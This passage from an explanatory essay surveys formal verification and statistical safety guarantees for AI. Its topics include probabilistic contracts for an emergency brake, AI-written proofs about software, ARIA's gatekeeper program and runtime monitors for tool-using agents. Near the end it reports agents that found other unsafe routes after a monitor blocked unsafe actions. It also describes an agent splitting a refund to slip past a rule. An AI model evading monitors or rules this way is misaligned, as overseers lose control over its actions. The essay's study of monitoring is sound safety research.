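The method can't be applied when a component has no specification, as with recognizing pedestrians. A contract about distance avoids this problem, but engineers still don't know under which conditions a network will satisfy it. Without that guarantee, they can't use the controller's contract to draw conclusions about the true distance. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry proposed inferring such contracts by analyzing the whole system, and extending the theory to guarantees that hold only with a certain probability.

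### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

In *ScenicProver*, first posted in November 2025, Vin and colleagues put probabilistic contracts into practice. Their tool accepts three kinds of evidence that a component satisfies its contract. A proof in the Lean proof assistant counts as a probability of 1. Random simulations give a lower bound on the probability at a chosen confidence level. For example, 1,000 runs without a failure give a bound of 99.3% at 99.9% confidence. Users can also enter an assumption, such as a manufacturer's guarantee, with its own probability and confidence.

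To combine two contracts, the tool adds their bounds and subtracts 1. Contracts with bounds of 0.99 and 0.97 fail at most 1% and 3% of the time. In the worst case the failures never coincide, so at least one contract fails up to 4% of the time and the combined bound is 0.96. This rule holds even if the failures are dependent. The tool also multiplies the confidence levels, so two levels of 99.9% give 99.8%, but this step requires the evidence for each contract to be independent. The combined bound falls as components are added, and ten components with bounds of 0.99 give a total of 0.90.

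Vin and colleagues tested the tool on an emergency brake that uses the middle of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. They assumed that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, that the laser is accurate without rain or snow, and that full braking works as required at least 99% of the time. When the car ahead is wide enough and there is no rain or snow, two of the three readings are close to the true distance, so the middle one must be too, whatever the camera reports. This proof covered 35% of the scenes, and they spent all their simulation time on the rest.

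After eight hours of simulation, the tool guaranteed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the whole system for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55% at the same confidence, which the combined method beat in 15 minutes. In a second study, a drone flew along a wall in the wind, and assumptions and proofs covered 53% of the scenes. The lower bound was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing alone, both at 99.9% confidence. People took a long time to write the Lean proofs for the brake, but Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof, so users don't have to trust the AI that wrote it.

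These figures are lower bounds, so the true probabilities may be higher, but 94.59% still allows for a failure in one scene out of 18. The improvement over ordinary testing also depends on the assumed sensor guarantees. If the radar is inaccurate for some wide vehicles, the error affects scenes that nobody simulated.

More importantly, neither study used a neural network to interpret images. The simulated sensors took the true distance or position from the simulator and added errors. In the braking study, the "camera" added only a little random noise. A real network can make large errors that persist from one image to the next, for instance in glare or fog. Vin and colleagues say their guarantees apply to the simulated system, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

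## What the approach can and cannot assure in today's AI systems

Safety engineers ask for a far stronger guarantee than the bound that Vin and colleagues obtained for their simulated brake. In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee gives an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, as a common requirement for safety-critical systems that contain an algorithm. The committee compares this with the best image classifier it cites, which labels 97.0% of the images in ImageNet correctly and so has an error rate 30 million times higher than the requirement.

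The comparison is rough, because the 97.0% is for a 2019 network and a picture counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. All errors also count equally, although some of those that Dreossi and colleagues found in their braking experiments were harmless. But the gap is so large that these details hardly matter, and the committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone can't close it. The committee wants engineers to make the whole system safe even though its learned components are not, for instance by adding radar and laser sensors that still work when the camera fails.

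Extra sensors don't always protect against each other's failures, because fog can blind a camera and a laser at the same time. If six sensors each missed 3% of obstacles independently, they would all miss the same obstacle less than once in a billion times. Testing can't confirm such a low rate. To show with 95% confidence that errors occur less than once in a billion trials, engineers need about three billion trials without an error, or more than 340,000 years of driving if each trial lasts an hour.

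About half of the committee's ten research gaps match challenges in "Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence". The committee asks for tools to specify what training data must contain, because it considers the training examples a learned component's only specification. It also wants explanations that work at scale, ways to detect when a network relies on a coincidence in its data, and safety measures for specific scenarios. Two other gaps concern how a network should express its uncertainty and how engineers can check that it does so accurately. None of the article's fifteen principles directly addresses these two gaps, although a monitor needs accurate uncertainty estimates to detect when a network should not be trusted.

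At the end of 2024, the National Academies committee described existing verification methods as "orders of magnitude behind" leading perception models. It considered it infeasible to scale these methods up to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. Verifiers have improved since then, but foundation models have billions of parameters, far more than any network in the 2026 competition.

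### Extending the idea to general-purpose AI

Some researchers want to apply the approach to these models anyway. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Seshia co-authored, sets out a framework with three parts that correspond closely to the verification question S ∥ E ⊨ Φ. One of its examples is a machine that makes DNA to order.

| Guaranteed safe AI | Verification question | Emergency brake | DNA synthesis machine |
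|---|---|---|---|
| World model | E | Other vehicles and the road | What a DNA sequence does once it exists |
| Safety specification | Φ | Gap of at least 2 meters | Risk of harmful use stays below a set limit |
| Verifier | The check that S satisfies Φ in E | Search for counterexamples in simulation | Proof that the machine respects the limit |

The AI system takes the place of S, the system to be verified. The verifier should produce a proof that other people can check, which may show that the probability of harm is below some limit. For such a guarantee, engineers need an adequate model of the world, a requirement they can write down, a model of the AI system that tools can analyze, and a proof. The model of the world and the requirement are much harder to supply for a general-purpose AI system, because its answers can affect almost anything.

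### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The verification ruled out certain faults in the program but did not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Dickson cites "Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence" in support, and points out that no autonomous car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

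Dickson thinks an adequate world model is out of reach for the most serious threats from AI. To predict precisely what a new virus does to people, scientists would have to simulate a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Scientists would also need data on the body's initial state. Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain at that rate would take 1.4 million petabytes. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, makes the same objection and thinks such a model would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

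According to a reply published with Dickson's essay, he attacks a stronger claim than his opponents make. They proposed machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and this doesn't require a simulated body. An engineer can give the machine a list of forbidden sequences and prove that it never produces one. The reply is right about this narrower goal, but a list can't include a virus that nobody has designed yet, and Dickson worries most about new viruses.

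Defenders of provable safety also argue that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be provable and reject designs that lack a proof. They don't need to simulate every atom either, since each branch of engineering already has models of its materials and rules for using them safely. And if a powerful AI must submit a proof with every design or action, a small trusted program can check it, so people don't have to trust the AI. These arguments are strong where engineers control the system and its surroundings, but weaker where the surroundings include people, because no branch of engineering has a comparable model of how people will use a piece of advice.

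The requirement is also hard to specify. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, and the chatbot's developer can't know where a user will post an answer. Similarly, a programmer can state that a program must resist every attack on itself, but a requirement that it never damage any other system would have to describe all those systems and their undiscovered bugs.

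Even with a proof, a user can't easily tell whether it applies to the system they are using, be it a machine in front of them or an online chatbot. Dickson expects that guarantees would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

Finally, he doubts that AI systems with human-level skill would make a decisive difference to modeling, since human experts have spent millions of hours on it. He thinks major help would come only from superintelligent AI, by which time it would be too late. He makes an exception for finding proofs, where he already saw good evidence that AI would be useful.

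### AI-written proofs about software

That exception has turned out to be important. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to require years of expert work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), this project took a few weeks.

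The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to look for crashes but cover only the inputs they try. Anthropic turned each test into a statement that the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the small core of a proof assistant called Rocq checked them. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library.

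OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs as about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Rocq checks every step, so people don't have to review the proofs, which are too long for anyone to review. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

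EconoTimes reports that the guarantee applies only to programs that do one thing at a time on a model of a RISC-V processor, with modeled Linux behavior and a fixed amount of memory. The libraries may still have other bugs. For example, an image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would pass as long as it never crashed. OpenNET reports that Claude went further with zlib, a compression method, and proved that the version in the Linux kernel follows the published standard.

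Other teams have extended the range of such proofs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers the entire run of a Linux program on x86 processors, which are much more common than RISC-V but harder to model. Both projects worked on compiled code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. By contrast, Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* explains that users of its verified cryptographic source code must still trust compilers and system libraries, which can fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes testing a verified version of zlib with generated inputs. The tests found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs, which the proof did not cover.

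In the verification question, S is the compiled program, E is the processor and operating system, and Φ is the requirement that the program exit normally. People had already designed and documented the processor and operating system, and the tests already contained the requirement, so only the proof was missing. AI can now supply that proof at a cost that was unthinkably low a few years ago. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the difficulty has moved to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions.

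### Why these proofs don't cover a model's behavior

Neural networks remain much harder to verify because training produces millions or billions of numbers that aren't organized into parts with definite purposes. Programmers do organize code this way, so a proof can handle one part after another. Goals such as "recognizes pedestrians" and "gives sound advice" also lack the exact meaning that "exits normally" has. The number of possible inputs doesn't explain the difficulty, since Claude's proofs cover every possible value of a 64-megabyte input, which has many more possible values than the brake's camera picture.

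The software that runs a language model is ordinary code, so Claude could in principle prove that it never crashes and does its arithmetic correctly. The model could still give dangerous advice because of its parameters, which such a proof doesn't cover.

Some researchers hope to turn the network into ordinary code. In *Provably Safe AI*, another talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes a network that learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the network's algorithm as a Python program, and the researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example but thinks the approach could extend much further. He also proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks at least quantitative safety bounds.

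Extracting a program from the network would give tools a system model they can analyze. A proof about the program would apply to the original network only if the two always agree, but engineers wouldn't need that agreement if they used the program in place of the network. The example also avoids the problem of writing the requirement, because addition has an exact definition.

Verified software can still protect people from some uses of AI, such as attacks on computer networks. *Formal Verification is Overrated* favors using AI to write such software, but argues that this is no substitute for work on AI safety. One reason is that developers who limited themselves to verified tools couldn't compete with those who build generally capable AI.

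### How ARIA changed its plans

ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, has run the largest test of these ideas described here, the £59 million Safeguarded AI program. When ARIA (2025) invited proposals, it planned to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Dalrymple, who led *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, directed the program.

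In November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled the part that was to develop specialized machine learning for this purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that each new frontier model over the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He expected many of the abilities he had planned to fund to arrive soon anyway, and thought it likely that no applicant would be selected. His new leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

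His successor, Ammann, adds in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) the political reason that international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The program therefore now concentrates on making society more resilient. It moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for AI-assisted modeling and proof.

Neither reason shows that gatekeepers can't work. But the program now starts with cybersecurity, where models and requirements are easiest to write, and plans to move to physical systems later. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. She also lists as unsolved a problem Dickson raised, which is how to show users that a proof applies to the system they are using.

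For systems with neural controllers, she places some hope in certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. The emergency brake has a simple one. Take the gap to a stationary obstacle and subtract the braking distance:

h = gap − v²/(2a)

While the car brakes at rate a, the gap shrinks at v meters per second. The braking distance shrinks at the same rate, so h stays constant. If h is at least 2 meters when braking starts, the car stops at least 2 meters from the obstacle.

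For a complicated machine, engineers can train a neural network to act as the certificate and then check that the network has the required property. This method still needs equations for how the machine moves, and nobody has such equations for a conversation between a chatbot and its user.

### Rules for language-model agents

Language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, offer an easier target than conversation. Every tool call has a name and definite values, so a monitor can compare it with a rule before it takes effect. A company might forbid refunds above $200 without a manager's approval:

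G ( refund > 200 ⇒ approved )

The monitor doesn't need to analyze the language model, just as the safety check in SOTER didn't need to analyze the drone's advanced controller. But an agent can grant two refunds of $150, and each will pass the monitor's check. To prevent this, someone has to foresee it and write a rule limiting the total.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of such methods in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They consider monitoring during operation the most mature way to enforce rules, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%, leaving about a third.

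Another study tested agents that carry out transactions for customers. The monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Fallbacks are also harder to design for such agents. A drone can often land or hover, but an agent that has cancelled a customer's old flight and can't book the new one has no equally safe way to stop.

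The rules themselves may be wrong. On one benchmark, language models preserved the right meaning in 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations from English into a formal planning language. A mistranslated rule can look correct, and a monitor that works correctly will then enforce the wrong rule. The National Academies committee, by contrast, describes language models as effective at such translation. The two assessments are hard to compare because results depend on the model, the formal language and how strictly researchers judge the meaning.

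Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade for certainty, because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow areas. They expect further studies to produce substantially different figures. Their systematic search also ended in May 2026, so their findings don't cover the newest agents. Even a perfect translator wouldn't fix the problem with the refunds, because the company never stated the rule it needed.

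### Statistical guarantees

Engineers can also limit a model's failure rate without explaining how the model works. The National Academies committee describes conformal prediction, in which a classifier gives a set of possible labels instead of one. Suppose engineers have 999 labeled pictures that the classifier hasn't trained on. They score each picture by how poorly its true label fits the classifier's output, and take the 990th-lowest score as a limit. For a new picture, they keep every label whose score is within the limit. If the new picture comes from the same source as the 999, the set has at least a 99% chance of containing the true label.

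The method works for networks of any size. But the 99% is an average over all pictures, so the method may fail much more often on rainy nights. It gives no guarantee once conditions change. And if a set contains both "pedestrian" and "shadow", a person or another part of the system still has to decide whether to brake.

Similar reasoning applies to a language model. If testers draw 3,000 prompts at random from a service's traffic and find no harmful answer, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the model fails on less than 0.1% of such prompts. A service that receives a million prompts a day could still produce up to 1,000 harmful answers daily. The bound depends on who judged the answers, because "harmful" has no formal definition. It also doesn't apply to attackers, who choose their prompts deliberately.
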